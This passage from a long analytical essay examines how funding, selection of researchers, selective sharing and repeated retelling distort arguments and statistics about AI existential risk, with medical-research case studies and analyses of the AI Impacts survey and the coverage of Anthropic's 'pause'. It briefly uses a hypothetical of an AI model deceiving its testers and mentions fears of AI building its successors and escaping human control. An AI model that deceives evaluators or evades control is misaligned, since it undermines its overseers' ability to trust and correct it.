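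Claims about causes made up 40.1% of the roots but 28.6% of the premises, and forecasts made up 25.7% of the roots but 10.7% of the premises. Facts made up 19.0% of the roots and 38.6% of the premises, while values made up 11.1% of the roots. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who thinks the danger is overstated, and Yampolskiy both treated extinction as unacceptable. They disagreed about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AI systems could make a failure recoverable, and whether past success with countermeasures is evidence about a disaster that allows no second try. Projects that brought sceptics and worried experts together also found that forecasts and causal models divided them more than values did.

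This makes it less likely that the two sides simply care about different things, but it does not rule out motivated reasoning on either side. Someone who wants AI development to continue does not usually state that wish as a premise. In Little's model, the wish would lead them to a forecast they find more comfortable, and the evidence leaves the most room for this in forecasts and causal claims. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why speakers argue as they do. Their method also relies heavily on the judgement of AI models, because 76% of the conclusions rested on at least one premise that the speaker had left unstated and the models filled in. Two of the three models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, companies with a stake in the debate, although human reviewers checked a sample of the extracted arguments.

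### Two lists, two answers

People can also reach different forecasts because they divide up the question differently. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith listed six steps that must all happen by 2070 for power-seeking AI to cause an existential catastrophe. The first is that such systems become feasible to build, and the last is that people lose power for good. Carlsmith gave the steps probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, each assuming the earlier steps had happened. Their product is about 5%, which Carlsmith later raised to more than 10%.

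Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about advanced AI for many years, listed conditions that must all hold for things to go well in *AGI Ruin Scenarios Are Likely (and Disjunctive)* (2022). For example, a leading developer needs a workable plan and enough time to carry it out, and governments must not get in the way. A long list of this kind makes safety look unlikely, just as Carlsmith's list of conditions for disaster makes disaster look unlikely.

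Suppose a cautious forecaster gives a 70% probability to every item on any list. If disaster requires six steps, its probability is then 0.7 to the sixth power, or about 12%. If safety requires six conditions, its probability is also about 12%, which puts disaster at 88%. If the lists describe the same future, the two answers conflict, because the chances of disaster and safety must add up to 100% and here add up to 24%. A forecaster who believes the chance of disaster is 12% would have to give each safety condition about 98%.

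A forecaster with a motive could choose the convenient list and then judge every item on it fairly, while an honest forecaster could take the same list from the first good essay they read on the subject. Readers can't tell from the final number which happened, but they can see how much of the answer came from the choice of list by asking the forecaster to fill in both.

When the two totals disagree, the mistake can be in either list. A list of steps to disaster underestimates the risk if it leaves out other routes, and a list of conditions for safety overestimates it if some of the conditions aren't necessary. The lists also differ in scope, since Carlsmith's estimate includes the chance that nobody builds the dangerous systems by 2070, while Soares assumes that somebody builds them.

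### The expectations of Anthropic's staff

*The AI expectations gap*, published by Anthropic in October 2026, reports surveys in which 91% of the company's staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The staff may know more, since they work with the technology every day and some of them see models before release. Hiring may also explain the gap, because people who expect rapid progress are more likely to apply to an AI company. Or the staff may be influenced by their financial stake, since many would gain if investors came to share their expectations. All three would produce a gap in the same direction, so the size of the gap is not evidence for one over the others.

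The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. That counts a little against the idea that the public is unaware of current systems, but the staff could still know more about how fast the systems are improving. Employees who did not respond may also have had different views.

Better data would compare people who differ in only one of the three respects:

| Comparison | If knowledge explains the gap | If hiring explains it | If stake explains it |
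|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants, before they have inside information or shares, and the public | Little difference, unless applicants already know more | Most of the gap is already there | Little difference, unless applicants already expect to gain |
| Staff with and without access to unreleased models, with similar jobs and shares | Those with access expect more | Little difference | Little difference |
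| Staff with large and small shareholdings, with similar jobs and access | Little difference | Little difference | Those with more shares expect more |

Even these comparisons could mislead. Enthusiastic employees may ask for more of their pay in shares, so optimism could lead to larger shareholdings rather than result from them. Random assignment would give clearer evidence. Anthropic could show confidential results to a randomly chosen half of a group of volunteers before asking for their forecasts, and to the other half afterwards. Changing someone's stake at random is harder, but a company could use a lottery to decide which employees may sell some of their shares early, then ask everyone the same questions. Several explanations could also be true at once, and each comparison would then show part of the gap.

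If staff also made predictions for the next six months, and those turned out more accurate than the public's, their views about 2030 would deserve more weight. That accuracy would not rule out hiring or financial stake as the source of their views, since a company can hire people because they are right, and people who own shares can also be right.

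## How money and careers decide which arguments get made

In the earlier example, an industry group slanted a debate by hiring ten like-minded economists, without changing anyone's mind. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes a real case from heart medicine in which this kind of selection contributed to a disaster.

### Paying people who already agree

By the late 1970s doctors knew that an irregular heartbeat set off most heart attacks, so drugs that suppressed irregular beats looked like a way to prevent them. Bernard Lown, the Harvard professor who proposed the idea, was cautious about it, and the Harvard group judged the drugs by whether patients died. That took years and cost a lot. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle judged the drugs by whether they suppressed irregular beats, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look effective. Drug companies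 chose to work with Morganroth and Winkle. When Winkle noticed possible deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth became highly influential, and over time counting irregular beats became the default method, even among researchers with no company money. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs made patients more likely to die. By one estimate, they had already killed tens of thousands of people, possibly hundreds of thousands.

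Morganroth recommended the same method in 1986 as he had in 1978, before he worked with the industry, so he could truthfully say that the money had not changed his views. Holman and Bruner call this process industrial selection, in which a funder finds researchers whose methods already favour its product and pays them to do more of the same work.

The money may still have influenced these researchers without their noticing, so Holman and Bruner simulated a community whose members are immune to such influence, to test whether selection alone would be enough. In each round, 20 simulated researchers decide whether to give patients a drug or withhold it. Patients do well 50% of the time without the drug and 45% with it, so withholding it is the right choice. Each researcher runs 50 to 100 trials of whichever option currently looks better to them, then updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule on their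 own results and their neighbours'.

Researchers also measure success in different ways, so one person's method might make the drug look 42% successful and another's 52%. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and the replacement copies the method of someone who is still there, with prolific researchers more likely to be copied.

Now a company enters and funds any researcher whose method overstates the drug's success rate by more than some threshold, such as three percentage points. The money pays only for extra trials, but those trials give the funded researchers' neighbours more data and attract more newcomers. If four of the 20 researchers qualify and everyone runs 75 trials a round, those four would train 20% of newcomers without the funding. With 100 extra trials each, they run 700 of the community's 1,900 trials and train about 37%.

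Even modest funding made the simulated community noticeably less likely to settle on the right answer, and more funding strengthened the effect. Funding had no such effect when everyone used the same method, because the company then had nobody to select. The simulation shows that selection can bias a field without corrupting anyone, but not how often this happens. The simulated researchers also never ask whether a colleague's method is sound. Real cardiologists eventually did, and many of the researchers with company funding played leading roles in the trial that exposed the drugs.

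In the simulation, independent funding made the problem worse when the funder backed the most productive researchers. Some of them were productive because the company had paid for their trials, so the independent money amplified the company's choice of researchers. Independent funding helped only when the funder ignored company-funded work in judging productivity. A charity or public agency that rewards AI researchers for long publication lists could make the same mistake if the lists are long because a company lent the researchers its computers.

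### Twenty honest studies and a misleading record

A group with an interest in the outcome can also choose which research results to pass on, without interfering in the research itself. Tobacco companies did this in 1954, when they sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised favourable research on smoking. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) calls this selective sharing and presents a model in which it can work well.

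Twenty research groups each give the same AI model ten chances to deceive its testers. Everyone agrees in advance that the model deceives people either 60% or 40% of the time, and the truth is 60%. All the groups do honest work, but with only ten tests each, chance alone will spread their results roughly like this:

| Deceptions in ten tests | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
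| Number of studies | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The groups together saw 120 deceptions in 200 tests, or 60%. Each deception multiplies the odds in favour of the 60% rate by 1.5 (0.6 divided by 0.4), and each honest answer divides them by 1.5. There were 40 more deceptions than honest answers, so the full record multiplies the odds by 1.5 to the 40th power, or about 11 million. Anyone who read all of it would be practically certain that the 60% rate was the true one.

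An industry group then sends a legislator only the three studies with fewer than five deceptions. Together they contain 11 deceptions and 19 honest answers, a likelihood ratio of about 1 to 26. A legislator who began at 50% now puts the chance that the model usually deceives people at 4%. Reading four ordinary studies as well, with six deceptions each, would only bring the legislator back to 50%. If the true rate were 40%, a campaign group could mislead the legislator just as badly in the other direction by sending only the three most alarming studies.

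In Weatherall and colleagues' simulations, policymakers hear directly from some scientists and from a propagandist who shares only real but misleading results. In many runs, every scientist became more than 99% confident of the truth while the policymakers became nearly certain of the opposite. Policymakers did better when they consulted more scientists and when the studies were larger. If one group had run all 200 tests in the example, the chance of finding fewer than 100 deceptions would have been well under 1%. When there were more scientists but policymakers consulted the same number, policymakers often did worse, because the propagandist had more misleading results to choose from. Even a well-meaning journalist who always reported one study from each side made policymakers slower to learn the truth.

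These policymakers treat the propagandist's studies as a random sample, a mistake that a real policymaker could avoid. If the legislator knew that twenty studies existed and that the industry group would have sent every favourable one, receiving only three would be strong evidence against the group. At a true rate of 40%, about thirteen of the twenty would have been favourable. Legislators usually won't know the total, but they can ask for it.

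Weatherall and colleagues also modelled a funder that runs its own studies and publishes only the ones it likes. Such a funder would do best to make its studies as small as possible. If the same 200 tests were split into 200 studies of one test each, the AI model would deceive no one in about 80 of them.

### How much sponsorship changes results in medicine

Medicine has the best measurements of how sponsorship affects research, because trial reports usually name their funders and many trials test similar products in similar ways. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 other studies were favourable, about 64 of every 100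 sponsored ones would be. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51), and their conclusions matched their results less often. Cochrane rates the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. There was too little evidence on reported harms to show whether sponsored studies differed.

Cochrane found no difference between the sponsored studies and the others on most of the standard checks for bias, and the sponsored studies did better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. A reader who inspected the sponsored studies one at a time might well have found nothing wrong.

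Drug companies' trials could favor their own drugs without any bias if companies put their money into better drugs. To account for this, Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against the same alternatives but had different funders. For example, the antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded solely by Effexor's maker, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. Across all the drugs, a drug looked 49% more effective when its manufacturer was involved in the trial.

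Oostrom found no sign that sponsors had chosen doses, patients or trial lengths to favour their drugs. When she added unpublished trials to the data, much of the effect disappeared, so the problem was mainly that companies published their successes and not their failures. This resembles the selective publication in Weatherall and colleagues' model. The effect was also smaller after leading medical journals began in 2005 to require researchers to register trials before running them, so registration seems to have helped.

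The figures of 1.27 and 49% shouldn't be applied to AI, because a drug trial has a standard outcome and a product that either beats its rival or doesn't, while much of the argument over AI risk consists of essays and forecasts. The protections are weaker too, since journals don't usually require researchers who study technology to register their experiments, as Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*.

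### Company money in AI research

The comparison with tobacco comes mainly from *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020). By 1986 the tobacco industry's research council boasted that it had spent more than $130 million on independent research and produced nearly 2,600 papers. Much of this was good science, but most of it had nothing to do with the effects of smoking. Lawyers often made the funding decisions, and they rejected proposals that accepted that smoking was dangerous. Abdalla and Abdalla see similar methods in technology companies' grants, conference sponsorship and ethics institutes. They don't claim that these companies intend to distort research, because it took lawsuits to reveal what the tobacco companies intended and nobody has forced technology companies to disclose their files in the same way. They also concede that technology companies, unlike tobacco companies,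 have probably done more good than harm.

Abdalla and Abdalla examined the funding of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 149 whose funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had received money directly from a large technology company at some point. Among those who had published on the ethics of AI, whom one would especially want to be independent, the share was 58% (19 of 33). It was also 58% among professors working on AI in general (48 of 83), so the data offer no sign that companies single out ethicists. They could not establish the funding of another 118 professors. If none of those had taken company money, the overall figure would drop from 52% to 29%.

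Counting papers instead of professors gives a much smaller share. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues (2025) searched the acknowledgements of nearly 50,000 papers from ten leading AI conferences for company funding. The share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Public and non-profit bodies funded about half of the papers from 2018 to 2022. But 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. The 9% is a minimum, because a company's employees have no reason to acknowledge it as a funder. The data end in 2022, before the boom that followed ChatGPT, and by then companies may have been publishing more of their work through their own channels.

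Employment gives a company more control than a grant does. Staff researchers usually sign confidentiality agreements and need approval to publish, and Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone". Bak-Coleman and colleagues give an example of how the standard of evidence can depend on the result. Researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook, once accepted a 10% significance level as enough evidence that the platform improved people's well-being. A later study by Meta and outside academics found that people who left the platform voted for Trump slightly less often. This result easily passed the usual 5% level but was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran. That correction was good practice, and the fault was in accepting weaker evidence for the earlier, favorable finding.

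The closest thing to a measurement of industrial selection in technology concerns social media. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in leading journals and found that 49% had an author with recent ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X through funding, collaboration or employment. Fewer than half of those papers disclosed the tie. The top 10% of authors had received 79% of the support, measured in years. Papers with ties got about twice as much attention as the others. They were unusually common in research on why users share misinformation and scarce in research on how the platforms work.

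One would expect this pattern if companies preferred research that blamed users, but also if experiments on users were easier to run with a company's help. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that they cannot prove the money changed what any researcher studied.

None of these studies recorded whether researchers with company money consider an AI catastrophe less likely than other researchers do. It isn't obvious which answer a company would pay for, since the leading AI developers employ many of the people who warn about the danger. Companies may have a clearer preference about topics. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) considers which kinds of safety work companies are likely to do themselves, which could help governments and philanthropists who want to fund the rest. A company would probably rather research dangers it can fix in the next model than dangers it can avoid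 only by not building that model.

### Who works on the case for alarm

Industrial selection works just as well with a charity as with a company. A foundation that offers grants and fellowships to people who worry about AI gives them years to develop their arguments, while people who dismiss the worry find other work. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 10%, complained in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* that a small, intelligent community had spent a lot of time producing convincing arguments for the danger, and that no community had put the same effort into arguments against it. A colleague in his forecasting group compared this to religion, where there are far more "full time" Christian apologists than full-time critics of Christianity. The apologists have an answer to every common objection,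 and a fair-minded visitor could easily take that as a sign that they are right.

When one side of a debate gets more work than the other, its case can look stronger than it is. Suppose each side has twenty good arguments still to be found, and a person working full time has a 5% chance of finding any particular one in a year. Forty person-years of work on the case for alarm would turn up about seventeen arguments, while four person-years on the case against would turn up about four. The alarmed side would win most debates, although the two cases are equally good.

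Sempere was writing about time and effort, not salaries, and gave no count of either. The imbalance has probably changed since then as well. Industry-backed groups now spend money to defeat AI laws, and Johnston found people with industry ties promoting the claim that the alarm is a "psyop". But paying people to attack a movement's motives is not the same as paying them to find the flaws in its arguments. Sempere's gap could persist even if the sceptics had the larger budget. (People also drop out of the discussion when the case fails to convince them, which would skew it even if nobody were paid.)

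Nirit Weiss-Blatt made a harsher charge in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* (2023), under the heading "AI Panic as a Business". She argued that for some campaigners, panic is the product, the career and the source of income. Her financial evidence is about the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. A $10 million donation from Elon Musk launched the institute in 2015, and Musk's foundation supplied €3.5 million of its €4 million budget for 2021. The institute thus depended heavily on one donor, who had already compared building AI to "summoning the demon". But this evidence covers a single organisation and is too old to show much about charitable funding in 2026. It also doesn't show that anyone adopted a belief for the money.

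Defenders of the safety groups often reply that the groups were saying the same thing when there was hardly any money in it. Sempere's own account supports this, since it dates the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar groups to the 2000s. This is a good answer to the charge that people became alarmed in order to get paid, but not to the charge of selection, because Morganroth had also held his views before the drug companies found him. The charge of selection depends on how many equally able people held the opposite view and got no funding.

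Another reply is that companies spend far more than charities. The limited figures in these sources fit that. Abdalla and Abdalla mention $300 million that Facebook promised in grants for journalism alone, which is 75 times the Future of Life Institute's whole budget for 2021, ignoring the exchange rate. But Facebook's grants were not for arguing about extinction, and most of what AI companies spend goes on building and selling AI. A fair comparison would count the people paid to argue each side, including safety researchers at the companies. Neither Sempere nor Weiss-Blatt attempts this, so the imbalance in paid argument is plausible but, unlike the companies' presence in AI research, remains unmeasured in these sources.

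A funder could test Sempere's suspicion more directly by paying a few able sceptics to develop their case for years and promising to publish whatever they produced. His colleague guessed that if sceptics had to explain themselves on the spot, their arguments would be weak and the other side would have good rebuttals, but that after years of work their case might be much more competitive. If the funded sceptics' best arguments still had good rebuttals, it would be harder to attribute the strength of the case for alarm to the number of people working on it.

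## How claims about AI risk change as they are repeated

Most people hear arguments about AI risk third or fourth hand, from a headline, a podcast or a friend, and the arguments change along the way, regardless of who funds them. People repeat "could" as "will", an offer to stop if everyone else stops as a plan to stop, and an imagined danger as an observed one. They may also prefer to repeat the most alarming or most comforting of several versions. These changes can happen without anyone lying or having a stake in the answer.

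### Passing a risk from person to person

In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) tracked how information about triclosan, a controversial antibacterial chemical, changed as it passed from person to person. The first person in each of 15 chains spent 18 minutes reading six media articles about the chemical's benefits and harms, then discussed it with a second person, who discussed it with a third, and so on. Each chain had about ten people, almost none of whom had heard of triclosan before.

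Most of the facts disappeared within a few conversations. In one typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces of information, of which 13 reached the second conversation and three reached the last, all distorted. People also added seven new items, two of which survived to the end. By then the chains had little in common. People in one were focusing on Greenpeace protests, and people in another on breastfeeding.

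Alarming statements lasted longer than reassuring ones. Moussaïd and colleagues fitted curves to their counts in which the share of statements left at position n is n^−0.62 for alarming statements and n^−0.96 for reassuring ones. At the tenth position, about 24% of the alarming statements and 11% of the reassuring ones remain. If a message began with equal numbers of each, a little over two-thirds of the statements left by then would be alarming.

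Messages don't always become more alarming as they are repeated. Speakers tended to shift the message towards their own opinion, and listeners then moved towards the tone of what they heard. The participants were fairly worried about chemicals to begin with, averaging 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. In simulations with other starting views, a neutral message usually drifted towards whatever the group already believed, so it became more comforting in an unworried group. If claims about AI behave the same way, a study's findings should sound more frightening after being passed along a chain of safety campaigners, and more soothing after a chain of venture capitalists.

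In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) ran 14 similar chains with written messages, half about nuclear energy and half about food additives. The messages about nuclear energy became significantly more negative as they were passed along, while those about food additives did not. Nuclear accidents are a standard example of a dread risk, one that people see as uncontrollable, involuntary, fatal and catastrophic, and human extinction fits that description at least as well.

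Partway along each chain, one participant also read the original, balanced articles. These participants distorted about 20% of the statements they passed on, compared with 61% for people who saw only the previous message, but their messages were not significantly less negative. With only seven chains per topic, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Still, giving people the correct facts may do little to correct a story's tone.

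Other experiments found that reassurance can spread better than warnings. In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain 'Danger' in network experiments*, players who might be facing a disaster could send "safe" or "danger" signals to their neighbours, and false reassurances spread faster than true warnings. In *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, false reassurances spread further than true warnings in the first round, but the warnings did better after that. The results may differ from those of the chain experiments because these players were signalling about a danger they might have to escape, whereas the people in the chains were only retelling articles.

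### The survey behind "half of AI researchers"

The best-known statistic about AI risk comes from a survey run in the summer of 2022 by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The group contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 (17%) responded.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives the wording of three relevant questions. The most general asked respondents to assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The worst was "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Respondents gave it a median probability of 5%, but 48% gave it at least 10%, and 25% gave it zero.

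AI Impacts also asked some respondents one of two more specific questions. The median answer was 5% for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and 10% for the probability of the same outcome resulting from "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The second probability can't logically be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is one of the ways AI could cause that outcome. AI Impacts suggested that the reversal came from chance differences between the two groups, or from people finding a more specific story more believable.

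The famous statistic that 50% of AI researchers believe there is a 10% risk comes from one survey question. The median answer was 10%, so half the people who answered gave 10% or more. According to Upcarta's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, the response rate was 4%, which would be roughly 170 people.

In 2023 Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology used the figure in their popular presentation "The AI Dilemma". BroBible's *Half Of Artificial Intelligence Researchers Believe AI Could Cause Humans To Go* quoted Harris as warning that 50% of AI researchers see "a 10 percent or greater chance that humans go extinct" because we cannot control AI. The presentation mentioned the survey three times, and Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* quotes it attributing the estimate to half of "over 700 top academics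 and researchers". *Video Link* records Raskin also asking a television interviewer to imagine boarding an aeroplane when half the engineers who built it say there is a 10% chance that it will crash and kill everyone.

As the claim was repeated, the answers of about 170 people were attributed to 700, and then to AI researchers in general. The repeated versions mentioned only extinction and left out the possibility that humanity survives but permanently loses its power. Harris used the question with the higher median instead of the broader one. The aeroplane comparison also makes the danger seem immediate, because passengers imagine a crash on today's flight, while the survey questions set no date.

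Techdirt called Harris's claim false, and the survey certainly didn't support it as a statement about half of all AI researchers. But the 4% response rate is also misleading, because it combines people who never responded with people who responded but weren't shown the question. Most of the people contacted never responded, which could bias the results if worried researchers were more likely to take part. AI Impacts then showed the question to a random subset of those who did respond, which makes the result less precise but does not bias it. With 170 answers, the margin of error on "half" is about eight percentage points either way. A reader who hears "4%" will probably think that 96% of researchers ignored the question, and so believe the survey is weaker than it is.

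AI Impacts' *FAQ* also notes that respondents were asked a similar question about "extremely bad" outcomes. The share who gave these at least a 10% chance was 48%, close to Harris's half, although "extremely bad" could include disasters short of extinction. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* reported that the share in a follow-up survey was between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording.

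The low overall response is the better criticism. The 48% amounts to at most about 350 people. The true share among everyone contacted could range from about 8%, if none of the people who didn't answer would have given 10% or more, to about 91%, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is likely. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* explains that the group usually offered money for completing the survey to avoid hearing only from worried people, but this doesn't show what the people who didn't answer thought.

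Some researchers also suspected that the survey's funding had influenced its framing, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts had received money from backers of effective altruism, a movement whose funders have supported campaigns on existential risk. Wording does seem to matter, since an earlier survey by other researchers got a median of 2% for a similar question. But the difference doesn't show which wording is fairest, or that the funding influenced the choice of wording.

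In a 2022 survey, 48% of the machine-learning researchers who responded gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at everything. A careful retelling would also mention that only 17% of those contacted responded. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which warns of extinction, gives the 48% figure and the number of respondents, 738, and describes the question correctly, so a claim can also become more accurate as people repeat it.

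### Anthropic's "call for a pause"

A more recent exaggeration concerns Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026. In it, Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described how much of the company's work its Claude models already did and what could happen if AI systems began building their own successors.

News organisations quickly turned this into a demand. SiliconANGLE's headline was *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026), and Good Morning America's was *Anthropic urges pause in AI development, says industry needs 'brake pedal'* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) gave Anthropic's conditions for a pause, but its headline left them out. More scholarly outlets also made mistakes, including the Council on Foreign Relations in *Why Anthropic is sounding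 the alarm on the next generation of AI* and Fudan University in *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026).

| Anthropic's text | Retelling |
|---|---|
| It would be good to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" | Anthropic is "calling for a global pause" (Good Morning America) |
| Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same | No mention of this condition (Good Morning America) |
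| If AI systems build their successors, today's rare misbehaviour could compound until people lose control | The latest models are beginning to show signs that they could escape human control (Good Morning America) |
| AI "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for" to the point of building its own successors, with no date | This could happen within two years (Fudan University) |
| In a test, Claude made a small AI training program run about 52 times faster than the version it started with | Claude could run its own operating code 52 times faster than eleven months earlier (Council on Foreign Relations) |

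The two-year date may have come from Clark. In May, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported his prediction of at least a 60% chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. SiliconANGLE's story on Anthropic's report then said Clark believed some models could be able to improve themselves within two years. Two weeks later, Fudan University attributed the two-year date to Anthropic's report itself. If the claim spread this way, Clark's personal forecast came to be repeated as a warning from the company, and the probability he had given was dropped.

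Some journalists were more careful. Chan and O'Brien (2026) wrote in *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* that the company wanted a coordinated way to pause. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* included Anthropic's statement that self-improvement was "not inevitable". TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* reported that Clark told the BBC the industry had a gas pedal but no brake pedal. Someone who makes that comparison could want the ability to pause without wanting an immediate pause.

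ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* corrected the headlines the following week. ControlAI, which campaigns for an international ban on superintelligent AI, quoted Clark as telling CNN, "We're going to keep building it." But the correction was selective too. ControlAI accused Anthropic of making no concrete commitments and did not mention the company's statement that it would expect to pause if others verifiably did. That is a weak commitment, but readers needed it to judge the accusation. A commenter on the forum LessWrong replied to the article that people who expect AI to go well with reasonable precautions can want the option of a pause and oppose a pause now without contradicting themselves.

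The exaggeration also affected the argument about motives, because a company that demands a pause while building as fast as it can looks more hypocritical than one that first wants a way to verify a pause. When Amodei did call on the industry to slow down in September, anyone who remembered only the June headlines could have missed that the call was new.

### The "95% failure rate" of corporate AI

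Reports of AI's failures also get stronger as they are repeated. In July 2025, Aditya Challapally and colleagues at MIT published *The GenAI Divide*, a report on how businesses were using generative AI. A month later, Fortune reported in a headline that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. Many people who think AI is overrated then repeated the figure.

In the report itself, 60% of organisations had evaluated a custom or specialised business tool, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had put one into production. So 95% of organisations had no such tool in production, but most of those had never run a pilot. Of the organisations that had, one in four put a tool into production. Nearly 40% of organisations reported deploying general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT.

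Fortune was not solely to blame, because the report also said that just 5% of "integrated AI pilots" were producing large returns, which is hard to reconcile with the breakdown. The evidence was also thin, coming largely from interviews with 52 organisations and a survey of 153 business leaders. The report was about whether companies were benefiting from the AI of early 2025, so even the correct figures are poor evidence of what AI models can do, and worse evidence of whether later models are dangerous.

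### Choosing a message and distorting one

Some people who pass on claims about AI risk test different versions and choose the one that works. For a master's dissertation at Oxford, Roniger divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a different article about catastrophic risks from AI. One article was frightening, one was hopeful about efforts to reduce the risk, and one moved from fear to hope.

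The frightening article raised people's estimates of the danger the most, with 9% of its readers rating the existential risk as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. It also had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development. But readers found it less credible, and it did no better than the other two at winning support for a federal regulator. The hopeful article won slightly more support for a regulator, though the difference could have been due to chance. A campaigner who wants a pause therefore has a reason to frighten people, while one who wants a regulator has a reason to explain how regulation could work. Roniger is cautious about such recommendations, partly because the study was exploratory. The study also used only one article of each kind, and the articles could have differed in other ways.

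Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, looked for messages that would make people act, for example by signing a petition. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, and tested them on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, and those about existential risk came last overall.

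This doesn't contradict Roniger's result, because Trippenbach and colleagues compared messages only with each other, and a message that ranked last could still persuade people. They also didn't measure whether anyone actually signed a petition. Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message could greatly affect a theme's result. A message about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme.

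Trippenbach and colleagues believe that the danger of extinction is real, but they recommend campaigning on jobs and children, hoping that safety tests and audits introduced for those reasons would also help prevent a catastrophe. A campaigner can follow this advice without saying anything false. Listeners could fairly complain if the campaigner hid the larger aim, but they can still judge the claims about jobs on the evidence. The same is true of a company that talks about medical research because this wins more support than talking about profits.

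Harris's statistic was different because it gave listeners a false idea of what the survey had found. A message can also mislead without containing a false sentence. Trippenbach and colleagues note that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, so vivid stories of people who killed themselves after talking to chatbots can draw attention to AI however rare such cases are. Even if each story is accurate, the audience may greatly overestimate the number of deaths. A company that publicised only its happiest users could create the opposite impression.

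Choosing which danger to talk about is therefore more defensible than choosing which evidence to give about one danger. Selective sharing of evidence is what misled the policymakers in Weatherall and colleagues' simulations. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether listeners would have good reason to revise their estimate if they heard what the sender left out. People who had accepted Harris's figure would have good reason to revise it if they learned that about 170 people had answered the question. If a campaigner gives evidence about job losses but worries more about extinction, learning this would give listeners much less reason to change their view of job losses.

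## Why people who hear the whole case tend to believe it

Some people go beyond the headlines and study the full case for AI risk, and those who know it best mostly believe it. Believers therefore like to ask critics whether they have engaged with the arguments. The economist Philip Trammell has described how a false claim could gain well-informed believers in the same way. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes the core of Trammell's model and applies it to AI.

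In the model, people hear a first round of arguments for an unusual claim. How strong the arguments seem to each person depends on how strong they really are, plus a random error that averages out to zero. People who find the arguments too weak leave. The others raise objections, hear a second round in reply, and again stay or leave. This produces the filter effect, in which most of those still listening after a few rounds are believers, because the later arguments reached only people who happened to find the earlier ones strong enough.

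This pattern is easiest to see when the case is a chain of steps that must all hold. Suppose 1,000 people start listening to a five-step case, and 80% of those who hear each step accept it.

| Step | Hear it | Accept it | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |
| 2 | 800 | 640 | 160 |
| 3 | 640 | 512 | 128 |
| 4 | 512 | 410 | 102 |
| 5 | 410 | 328 | 82 |

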